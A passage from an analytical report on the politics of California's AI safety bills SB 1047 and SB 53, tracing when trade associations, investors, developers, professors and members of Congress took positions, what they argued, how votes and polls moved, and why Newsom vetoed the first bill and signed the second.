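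The lists also name no individual professors, because they record organizations. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, had endorsed the bill, and the Judiciary Committee's staff quoted them at length. The professors who later attacked the bill had not yet come forward.

All nine of the April opponents still opposed the bill in June, and ten more had joined them. Only two of the ten, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, mainly represent technology companies or their region. The others included associations for fuel sellers and convenience stores, for land title companies, and for firms that supply roadside barricades. None of their members would have trained a frontier model. The likeliest explanation is that the California Chamber of Commerce, known as CalChamber, asked its usual allies to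 add their names, which took almost no effort. Hojnacki's warning about counting groups applies here, because not all ten new opponents had something to lose.

The supporters' list has the same weakness, since a student club at Harvard or MIT counts as much as SEIU California, one of the state's largest unions, which joined between the two hearings. Few if any of the companies on the list would have had duties under the bill. Five April supporters were missing from the June list, including the Future of Life Institute, whose representative had testified in favor. The institute had told the Judiciary Committee that it wanted a stricter bill, with independent audits, which may explain its absence. But the lists don't give reasons, and the omission could also be a clerical error.

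Four groups took conditional positions. If legislators amended the bill, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy would support it, while BSA, which represents business software companies, and California Life Sciences would drop their opposition.

### Whether the sponsors were a special interest

Critics of the bill said its supporters were a narrow movement funded by a few wealthy donors and did not speak for Californians. The April list lends this charge some support, because the largest block of advocacy groups on it is AI safety organizations, a kind of nonprofit that usually depends on grants. Walker's survey suggests this is not unusual, since most citizen groups start with outside funding.

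Opponents also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest because he owned shares in an AI company. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave up equity worth about $20 million in response.

The supporters' best reply is that a diffuse interest always needs someone unusually motivated to represent it, and that the law would protect the donors no more than anyone else. They could also cite a poll, described by Astral Codex Ten, in which Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25. People on both sides of the debate had worked out the wording together. Polls on a bill that few people have heard of mostly measure reactions to a short description, so this one does not show that the public had asked for the bill, but it does make it hard to argue that the sponsors were acting against the public's wishes. The critics were right about who did the organizing, but they had much less evidence that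 it served a private interest, and Hendrycks removed the clearest example by giving up his shares.

### The associations' case

Chamber of Progress (2024) sent its letter of opposition to the Judiciary Committee on March 11 (day 33, a timing share of 0.14). CalChamber's coalition had written by March 29 (day 51, a share of at most 0.22), when staff completed an analysis that quoted its letter. Both letters came before the first vote. The day after that vote, CalChamber published a summary of its objections, including the size of the penalties, so any member company that followed its news could have known the stakes by early April.

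The coalition's fullest statement is *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a May 8 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee from the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) and nine other associations. They sent it 91 days after the bill was introduced, while it was still in its first chamber, and copied the legislative office of the governor, who later vetoed the bill.

Their lead argument was that regulating AI safety was the federal government's job. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing guidelines. They said California would add a second set of definitions and a second regulator. Wiener answered at the hearing by asking how many laws Congress had passed on social media or data privacy. He recalled lobbyists telling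 him in 2018 to leave net neutrality to Congress, which had still not acted six years later. President Trump's revocation of the Biden order in January 2025 supported his point.

The associations had a stronger case on vagueness. They asked what counted as "industry best practices" when the industry had settled on so few, how wide a "reasonable margin for safety" had to be, and which benchmarks would decide whether a smaller model performed as well as a covered one. The Judiciary Committee's staff agreed that parts of the text were unclear. The associations also predicted in their letter that any threshold based on computing power would be obsolete within a year. Legislators disagreed and used the same 10^26 figure in SB 53, though without the clause about similar performance.

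The coalition said the bill created a catch-22 because a developer had to judge a model safe before training it but could only make that judgment by training it. The Judiciary staff replied that the bill only required a developer to decide whether it could make that judgment, and that training could go ahead under safeguards if it couldn't. In April, Wiener turned the determination into an optional "limited duty exemption", which the coalition dismissed as a change of name. The Assembly privacy committee's staff then quoted the catch-22 argument with some sympathy and proposed abolishing the exemption. That change removed the only way out of the bill's duties, so every developer of a covered model would have had to assess its risks.

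The coalition's third objection concerned misuse by other people. The early text counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The coalition thought liability should fall on the person who meant to do harm. It also argued that nobody could publish a model for free download and still be able to shut down every copy. The June amendments met this last complaint by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

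The first complaint was harder to fix. Under the June text, a developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone had trained it further using 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the original minimum. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of additional training. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. OpenAI reported that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, so a model can start to behave differently after extra training on one 65-millionth as much data as it was originally trained on. Staff left the threshold in place and proposed letting the Frontier Model Division revise it from 2027.

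Finally, the Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would protect the biggest companies. A "derivative" model, one built on an existing model, escaped most of the duties, while a newcomer training its own model from scratch had to meet all of them. Wiener pointed out that the Chamber's members included Google, Meta and Amazon, and asked why large companies were complaining about a bill that supposedly favored them, but this didn't answer the argument. The better answer was that few newcomers had the roughly $100 million needed to train a covered model. However, the April text set no minimum cost, so the bill could have reached more newcomers as computing got cheaper. By early June it covered a new model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million.

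The May 8 letter also objected to criminal liability for false certifications, the expense of a new state office in a bad budget year, and the focus on large models when small ones could be dangerous too. Newsom later used a version of that last argument in his veto message.

### Why the votes barely moved

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) reproduces the official history, which includes the Senate's votes, and LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists the committee tallies.

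| Date (2024) | Body | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| April 23 | Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| May 6 | Appropriations Committee (to the suspense file) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| May 16 | Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 |

Some of the missing votes may have been quiet opposition, since a California bill needs a majority of all members and not voting has the same effect as voting no. Others were surely absences, because senators leave hearings to attend other ones.

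The best evidence of what senators were thinking is CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a transcript of the April 2 hearing. Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, called the bill a work in progress at the start of a very long journey. He then listed problems he saw in it, including the starting date, the undefined legal standard for lawsuits, and a rule that might make a company 1 percent at fault pay all the damages. Wiener agreed to work on nearly every one, and Umberg said he expected the bill to pass.

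Dave Min, a Democrat, doubted that California could hire regulators good enough for the job and urged Wiener to pare the bill down, but said he would vote yes anyway. Roger Niello, a Republican, said he couldn't support the bill as it stood but respected the effort too much to oppose it. An early veto point helps opponents only if someone there is willing to use it, and these senators could keep the conversation going by voting yes or abstaining, which committed them to very little.

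Wiener or the committees amended the bill five times in the Senate, which gave doubtful members a reason to wait for the next draft. Not all of the amendments favored the trade associations. Umberg had asked whether the bill should allow punitive damages. By the end of April it did, and the coalition complained about this in its May letter.

The associations also had a credibility problem. The Chamber of Progress had said the bill's dangers had "no basis in reality". The Judiciary staff answered by quoting a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They added that seven leading companies had promised the White House to run safety tests much like the ones in the bill. The developers could have explained why they supported the tests but not the law, but none had taken a position under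 its own name, so the associations had to argue against their own industry's public statements.

Umberg's remarks also suggest that the written record is incomplete. He said the committee had received only two letters in opposition, one from the Chamber of Progress and one, evidently, from CalChamber's coalition, but "a bazillion phone calls". He didn't say who had called. If the callers included companies or investors that later presented themselves as newcomers, those groups opposed the bill early but went public late. The callers may equally have been ordinary residents or the same lobbyists calling repeatedly.

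The associations' best opportunity was to rewrite the bill. When the Chamber of Progress repeated its argument about newcomers, Umberg invited it to propose changes, asking for actual language instead of a concept. Wiener immediately said that he rejected the argument and was not promising an amendment based on it. Even so, the $100 million floor added by June did part of what the Chamber had asked for. The list of opponents had doubled since April when the Assembly privacy committee approved the bill 8–0 on June 18.

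## California's SB 1047, mid-June to September 2024: investors, professors and the veto

By mid-June 2024, SB 1047 had passed the Senate 32–1 and cleared its first Assembly committee with no votes against. Nearly all the organizations on record against the bill were trade associations. Over the next nine weeks, investors, large developers, well-known researchers and members of Congress opposed it under their own names. Legislators still passed it, by smaller margins, and Newsom vetoed it.

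### Who arrived, and when

Investors acted first. Andreessen Horowitz is one of the largest US venture capital firms, and Y Combinator funds and trains very young startups. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz released an open letter a week before Wiener published his reply, dated July 1. The firm's letter came on about day 138 of the bill's 235 days, a timing share of 0.59. Y Combinator had also attacked the bill by July 1, and it organized a letter from startups.

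According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Andreessen Horowitz then launched a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Schattschneider would have expected this from a side that was losing in committee and needed more supporters.

The large developers also began taking positions on the bill under their own names. Transformer found that the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, finished by July 1, listed Google as opposed unless amended, IBM as opposed outright and Meta as having "concerns". OpenAI did not take a position under its own name until August 21.

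| Who | Public position | Date (2024) | Day | Timing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against** | | | | |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Open letter | About June 24 | 138 | 0.59 |
| Y Combinator | Public statements | By July 1 | 145 at most | 0.62 at most |
| Google and Meta | Committee analysis | By July 1 | 145 at most | 0.62 at most |
| Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | Statements in the press | By July 15 | 159 at most | 0.68 at most |
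| Eight members of Congress | Joint letter to Newsom | August 15 | 190 | 0.81 |
| Nancy Pelosi | Public statement | August 16 | 191 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI | Letter to Wiener | August 21 | 196 | 0.83 |
| **For, or conditionally for** | | | | |
| Anthropic | Letter asking for amendments | July 23 | 167 | 0.71 |
| Elon Musk | Post on X | August 26 | 201 | 0.86 |
| Employees of AI laboratories | Open letter to Newsom | September 9 | 215 | 0.91 |

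The Chamber of Progress, by comparison, had written to the Senate at a share of 0.14. Dating Andreessen Horowitz's opposition from its longest letter, which it sent to Wiener on August 2 (day 177, a share of 0.75), would make the opposition look more than five weeks later than it was.

Some of these companies had probably been lobbying before they took a public position. Wiener told Goldman that the industry had hired "some excellent lobbyists", and that he had accepted some amendments from companies that had not taken a hard position against the bill. The opposition in June and July still surprised supporters. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, said he had not foreseen such a massive counter-offensive.

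### What the investors argued

In its August 2 letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI development companies. This gave it a large indirect stake in the bill, even though it would never train a frontier model. Most of its objections repeated those the trade associations had made in the spring: the text was vague, the shutdown duty was excessive, and the bill would hurt newcomers and open models while large companies with "armies of lawyers" coped.

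Andreessen Horowitz also made a constitutional argument. US courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden trade between states far more than they benefit the state's own residents, and the firm said SB 1047 was such a law. It said the bill could apply to developers that did no business in California or with Californians. No court ruled on this, because the bill never took effect.

The firm also said the bill was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to build a biological weapon or launch a large cyberattack. This was one of its weaker arguments, because criminal law punishes an attacker after an attack, and the penalty may not deter someone planning mass murder. SB 1047 would have made the developer take precautions beforehand.

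Several arguments passed from the associations to later opponents, and some reached Newsom's desk.

| Argument | Spring | Summer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill hurts newcomers | Chamber of Progress | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Legislators narrowed the coverage |
| Certifications create criminal liability | CalChamber's coalition | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz | Legislators removed the perjury clause |
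| Safety rules belong to the federal government | CalChamber's coalition | OpenAI | Newsom rejected it |
| Small models can be dangerous too | CalChamber's coalition | CalChamber's coalition again | Newsom adopted it |

People who read the same bill can find the same faults independently, so shared arguments do not prove coordination. One chain of citations is clear, though. Li criticized the bill, Pelosi cited Li when she came out against it, and the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a one-sided briefing for legislators before the final votes, quoted Pelosi calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The associations had no famous name to quote when they began the campaign.

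### Claims that did not hold up

Y Combinator's startup letter made the most disputed claim of the summer, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called it categorically false, according to Transformer. The bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury is a deliberate lie, and Andreessen Horowitz conceded that it requires willfulness and knowledge of the facts. A founder who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury, so the claim was false.

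Andreessen Horowitz's own version was more careful and had some merit. Officers would have had to swear to rough judgments about the size of possible harms. Their lawyers would have told them to list every danger they could think of, so regulators would have learned very little from the certificates.

The firm had weaker support for its claim that even early-stage startups routinely exceeded the bill's $100 million threshold. It cited startups that had raised more than $100 million from investors, but the threshold applied to the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. A company also has to spend the money it raises on staff, offices and training other models.

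The letter also listed three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for models made by further training a covered model. Google, Meta and probably OpenAI had trained these three from scratch, so the higher threshold of 10^26 applied to them. Wiener had told senators in April that no existing model was that large. The firm was right that the computing used in training runs was growing about fourfold a year and that several models would soon pass 10^26. But the bill covered a new model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train, and as computing gets cheaper, the cost of training a model of any given size eventually falls below that amount.

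Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. But the duties for lightly modified copies stayed mainly with the original developer. The real danger to startups was indirect, because developers responsible for other people's copies might stop releasing their models for download. Goldman also reported this fear, which was reasonable.

In a late August alert, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a developer would be "automatically liable" for harm from a product that somebody else built on its model. By then the bill required developers to take reasonable care, as the Chamber acknowledged elsewhere in the alert. This is close to the opposite of automatic liability, because a developer who takes reasonable care has met its duty.

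Wiener also wrongly claimed in his July 1 letter that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists a limit on civil penalties for violations that cause no harm, which the bill would not have needed if his claim had been right.

### The professors

When the Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill in the spring, its staff could quote Hinton and Bengio as representing the field. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and was then Meta's chief scientist, opposed the bill. So did Andrew Ng, the founder of the research group Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose work on image recognition helped start the current AI boom. In early August, Li argued in a *Fortune* opinion article that the bill would harm open models and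 academic research. The next day, Hinton, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig released a joint letter calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

Supporters and opponents of the bill disagreed about whether the law should regulate models or their uses. Ng told Goldman that he wanted rules against harmful applications, such as fake pornography made without the subject's consent. Wiener replied that other California bills dealt with those harms and that one bill couldn't do everything. Rules on uses work well when the user is a business with something to lose, but they do little to stop a person who wants to cause a disaster or to prevent an accident inside a laboratory before anyone has used the model. Someone who thinks both risks are remote will find Ng's approach sufficient, so the two sides were partly arguing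 about how dangerous the next generation of models would be.

Open models were also an issue because many academics depend on them. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, agreed with making developers more accountable. But he told Goldman that the bill's authors had misunderstood who builds large models. Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train them, and the bill's duties would have applied to those groups if they spent enough.

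Each camp questioned the other's motives. Li had co-founded World Labs, a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. LeCun worked for Meta, and Ng ran a fund that invested in AI companies. Critics of the bill pointed to its sponsors' ties to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on preventing human extinction. Goldman reported that Hendrycks advised Musk's company xAI and that his nonprofit took money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to the movement.

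These interests were real and deserved disclosure, but they prove less about the critics' arguments than either side claimed. Li's argument about academic research would have been just as strong or weak from a professor with no company, and other researchers without startups made similar points. LeCun had been publicly skeptical of catastrophic AI risk for years before the bill existed. The conflicts of interest gave readers a good reason to check the critics' factual claims, several of which were wrong.

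The split among famous scientists mattered mostly because few legislators can judge for themselves whether a model might help someone make a weapon. When the scientists seemed to agree, legislators could defer to them, but once Li and LeCun had spoken against the bill, legislators who disliked it could defer to those two instead. After his veto, Newsom asked Li to help lead the expert group that shaped his next steps.

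### The supporters' own latecomers

The bill's supporters also gained allies late, most importantly Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the law was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. In July the company wrote to Wiener that it could support the bill if he amended it. After he did, Amodei wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but he did not plainly endorse it.

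Five days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass the bill. In September the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Most of those companies opposed the bill or had not backed it. In a press release copied on Longterm Wiki, Wiener's office also listed Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, among the bill's supporters.

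Hendrycks had expected investors to fight the bill whatever it contained. The employees are harder for collective action theory to explain, because they risked their standing at work for a benefit everyone in the state would share. Patrons and selective incentives do not explain this well. Some of the employees had presumably seen the systems that worried them.

### What the polls measured

Both sides claimed public opinion, and the numbers depended heavily on what pollsters told people first.

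| Poll (2024) | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the Center for AI Safety | Companies would have to test AI models for safety risks | 77% | not given here |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | Companies would test models and be liable for catastrophic harm if they took no precautions | 70% | 13% |
| Wording that people on both sides agreed | A joint description of the bill | 62% | 25% |
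| For CalChamber | A new state agency would control AI development, small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars, and companies might leave | 28% | 46% |

CalChamber's description was the most misleading. Fines for repeat violations could reach $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold, but a company that spends $100 million on one training run is not a small startup in the ordinary sense.

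The supporters' questions were fairer but also left things out. They made safety tests sound free and didn't mention open models or the cost of audits. But *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, was right that several polls had found broad support. The jointly worded poll is the best of the four, but the support it found was probably too weak to change anyone's vote in an election, so Newsom had little to fear from a veto.

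### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on August 7 and released it on August 15 by a vote of 11–3, with amendments that Wiener had accepted. They changed the parts that critics had attacked most:

- **Perjury.** Developers would submit a statement of compliance to the attorney general without swearing to it under penalty of perjury.
- **The new agency.** The Frontier Model Division disappeared. A smaller Board of Frontier Models, inside an existing state agency, would approve changes to the definition of a covered model.
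- **Lawsuits before any harm.** The attorney general lost most of the power to seek penalties for a violation that had hurt nobody.
- **The legal standard.** Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, where an earlier draft had asked for "reasonable assurance" that they had done so.
- **Modified models.** A company that further trained somebody else's covered model would take on a developer's duties only if it spent at least $10 million on that training.

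Much of the bill survived in the final text. According to the official summary, reproduced by BillSponsor, it still required a written safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents, and checks on customers who bought very large amounts of computing power. It also kept the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and it exempted safety plans and audit reports from public records requests. Andreessen Horowitz had complained two weeks earlier that competitors could use such requests to obtain trade secrets.

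Anthropic was one of several sources of the amendments to SB 1047, although the title of Crouse (2024), *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, names only Anthropic. The company had asked Wiener to limit lawsuits brought before harm occurred, and it got much of what it wanted. But the associations had objected to the perjury penalties and the new agency in May, and open-source developers had objected to the rules on modified models.

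The amendments separated opponents who wanted a different bill from those who wanted no bill. Anthropic moved toward support. The California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged the changes but told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. In a letter six days after the committee vote, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticized any provision. He had a point, since a company that wanted better text would have named the clauses it disliked and done so sooner.

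### The final votes

Newspapers and press releases give conflicting counts for the last two votes. The figures below come from the official history on BillSponsor. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) confirms the August 28 floor vote name by name.

| Date (2024) | Body | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
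| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the Senate vote as 29–9. His staff most likely published each count before it was final. One Assembly member switching from yes to no would change 49–15 to 48–16.

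Opposition in the Assembly crossed party lines. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against the bill, and two Republicans voted for it. The voting record also shows some quiet opposition. Of the 77 members who voted on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047, 13 (six Republicans and seven Democrats) did not vote on it. One of them, Stephanie Nguyen, was presiding at the time, which may explain why she did not vote. As in the Senate, not voting had the same effect as voting no.

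The summer campaign seems to have given reluctant senators a reason to openly vote no on Wiener's bill. Between May and August, yes votes fell only from 32 to 30, while no votes rose from one to nine and the number of senators not voting fell from seven to one. Most of the new opposition probably came from senators who had never supported the bill. After the August vote, opponents could stop it only if the governor vetoed it.

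Wiener also lacked the votes to override a veto, which takes 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. He had three more than he needed in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

### The veto

The Legislature sent Newsom the bill on September 9, and he had until September 30 to act on it. He had kept quiet about it in public all summer. On September 17, at a conference hosted by the software company Salesforce, he said he worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. He vetoed it on September 29.

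In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model, whether it made critical decisions and whether it handled sensitive data, so even basic functions would face strict standards if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

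Newsom accepted only some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He thereby rejected the argument for leaving regulation to the federal government, which the associations had put first in May and OpenAI had made in August. His veto message centered on the associations' point about small models, which had come near the end of their May letter.

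Newsom's two main objections both have good answers. The state can regulate small models as well as large ones, and the largest are the likeliest to have new and unexamined abilities. A powerful model whose owner uses it to write emails can still do harm if someone steals it and uses it for something else. Yet there is a serious case that Newsom vetoed the bill on its merits. Respected researchers had made similar objections, and the bill was new, complicated and still changing a week before the final vote. He also signed many other AI bills that month.

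Newsom's later conduct is a reason not to take his veto message entirely at face value. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. If ignoring small models had been a fatal flaw, he should have vetoed that bill too. The more important difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care, penalties for harm, mandatory audits and a shutdown requirement on developers, while SB 53 imposes none of these. Those burdens probably troubled him more than the choice of threshold, although concern about them is also a judgment on the bill's merits.

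The associations had copied Newsom's legislative office on their letter in May, and Wiener told Goldman in July that his own side was doing outreach to the administration. On August 15 Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and five other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom that they would support a veto. Lofgren had sent Wiener her objections the week before. Pelosi announced her opposition on August 16. Their opposition let Newsom, a Democrat, refuse a Democratic bill without seeming to side only with investors. Astral Codex Ten's sources among the supporters suspected that rich donors had more influence than the arguments. That is possible, but the public evidence shows only that opponents had access to him and supporters had some too.

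### Which explanations of lateness fit

Reliance on trade associations best explains the large developers' late opposition. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to groups that did, though members do not always agree with their association. Those groups had publicly opposed the bill since March or April, so the companies could wait before risking their own reputations. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to regulate AI, so opposing a safety bill early and alone would have been awkward for the company.

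The idea that opponents waited because the bill seemed unlikely to pass fits the late summer better than the spring. The members of Congress wrote to Newsom on the day the bill left the suspense file, Pelosi spoke the next day, and OpenAI wrote six days later. But the bill had won its first two committee votes 9–0 and 11–0 in April, so a firm watching those votes had no reason to think it was dying. Companies may have stayed calm because they expected Newsom to veto it, though he had not committed himself either way.

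Divided attention most plausibly explains why founders, professors and some investors opposed the bill late. Fortune (2024) attributed the bill's national profile to vocal pushback from Silicon Valley, so each wave of opponents helped inform the next. Not everyone was inattentive, though. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentauros AI, told Goldman that he had read every version of the bill.

Learning what was at stake can't by itself explain when the investors attacked the bill, because the bill was becoming less threatening to startups at the time. The $100 million floor was in the text by June 5, almost three weeks before Andreessen Horowitz's open letter. A mistaken view of the stakes fits the timing much better. The claims about jail and the threshold were both wrong and made the bill look more dangerous to small companies than it was.

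Supporters were more clearly reacting to the other side than opponents were. Hinton, Bengio and Russell published their letter one day after Li's article. On August 29, the day of the last Senate vote, Bengio answered Li in *Fortune*, which had published her article. Among opponents, the best example is Andreessen Horowitz's August 2 letter, a point-by-point reply to Wiener's letter of July 1.

Both sides mobilized in September because they could lobby a single decision-maker. The laboratory employees released their letter to Newsom on September 9, the day the bill reached his office. But Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had begun their campaigns in June, when the bill still faced two committees and two floor votes, and their form letters went to legislators. They seem to have tried to defeat the bill in the Legislature first.

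## California's SB 53: a second bill after the veto

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, just over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. This time the trade associations objected within days of seeing the frontier-safety text. Anthropic supported the bill, and no investor or large developer joined the official lists of opponents.

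### The governor's expert group

In September 2024, after the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its task, as quoted in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, was to help California develop "workable guardrails" through a science-based analysis of where frontier models were heading. Li, who had attacked SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of UC Berkeley's computing college. Li's role probably reassured opponents of the first bill, and it made her unlikely to criticize a second bill based on the group's advice.

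The group released a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach: because developers know the most about their own models, the state should let them choose how to manage the risks, but make them disclose what they do and have outsiders check. The group pointed to the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and to energy companies, whose internal forecasts of long-term harm might have led to earlier action if independent bodies had examined them.

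The group recommended that developers publish their risk assessments and safety measures, that they report serious incidents, that whistleblower protection cover dangers that break no law, and that third parties evaluate models. It endorsed no bill, but SB 53's sponsors wrote a letter, quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), that matched the first three recommendations to specific clauses of the bill. The group also suggested using computing power only as a first filter for coverage and warned against thresholds based on company size, but SB 53 has thresholds for both.

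### Six months without a frontier-safety text

Until July, SB 53 was a much smaller bill. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described it as having two parts, the plan for CalCompute and protection for employees who reported critical risks at developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. The committee had received no timely opposition.

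On July 8, Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to require safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports. The expert group's final report, published three weeks earlier, is the most likely reason for the timing. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light", and Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credited the group's recommendations.

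Whatever Wiener intended, the delay took away five of opponents' chances to block the new text. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, which reproduces the official history, shows that the smaller bill had already passed three Senate committees, the full Senate (37–0) and the Assembly Judiciary Committee, all unanimously. The new text arrived on day 182 of 265, leaving opponents 83 days and six decisions to influence: two hearings in the Assembly privacy committee, one decision in Appropriations, a vote in each chamber, and the governor's signature.

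At least one opponent seems to have written in a hurry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted a July letter that attacked a $100 million computing-cost threshold, but the bill's new text did not use that threshold to decide who had to publish a safety plan.

The ordinary timing share is misleading here because nobody could oppose the text before it existed, so the table adds a second share, counted from July 8.

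| Who | Position | Date (2025) | Share from January 7 | Share from July 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Sponsors | By April 8 | 0.34 at most | Before the text |
| CalChamber, Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet | Oppose unless amended | July 12 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | By July 16 | 0.72 at most | 0.10 at most |
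| BSA, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation | Oppose | By September 9 | 0.92 at most | 0.76 at most |
| Anthropic | Support | By September 11 | 0.93 at most | 0.78 at most |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Not on the lists | None | None | None |

In mid-July the privacy committee's staff listed six opponents of SB 53, counting conditional ones, compared with 21 at the equivalent hearing on SB 1047. The AI safety nonprofits were as prompt as before, and Redwood Research, the Center for AI Policy and others were among the 40 listed supporters.

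The four absent companies may still have been active. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, implies that OpenAI resisted SB 53. If so, it did so through an association, in private, or at least outside the committee process.

Anthropic also influenced the bill earlier than its late date suggests. On July 7, the day before Wiener's amendment, it published a proposal for transparency rules. Committee staff cited that proposal when they added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill nine days later.

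### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 was at its strongest after the July 16 hearing. The privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added audit requirements that day "despite renewed tech objections" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025).

| Duty | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, after the July hearing | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, with penalties tied to computing cost | No duty of care; fines of up to $10 million for breaking the bill's rules | No duty of care; fines of up to $1 million |
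| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No specific duty |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Transparency | Publish redacted safety documents | Publish a detailed plan, test results and assessments of in-house use | Publish a plan and summaries; send summaries on in-house use to the state in confidence |
| Incident reports | Required | Include loss of control that damages property, and a model's first crossing of a danger threshold | Three of the four kinds require actual harm |
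| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Public computing | CalCompute | CalCompute | CalCompute |

Wiener had dropped the duty of care and the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models before the trade associations wrote their first letter about the new text. He made those cuts because of the veto, so the 2024 campaign influenced them only to the extent that it caused the veto.

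The later cuts are better documented. The audits were still in the text that the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) considered on August 20, but not in the September 5 version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill, and its staff wrote that the purpose was "to address opposition concerns".

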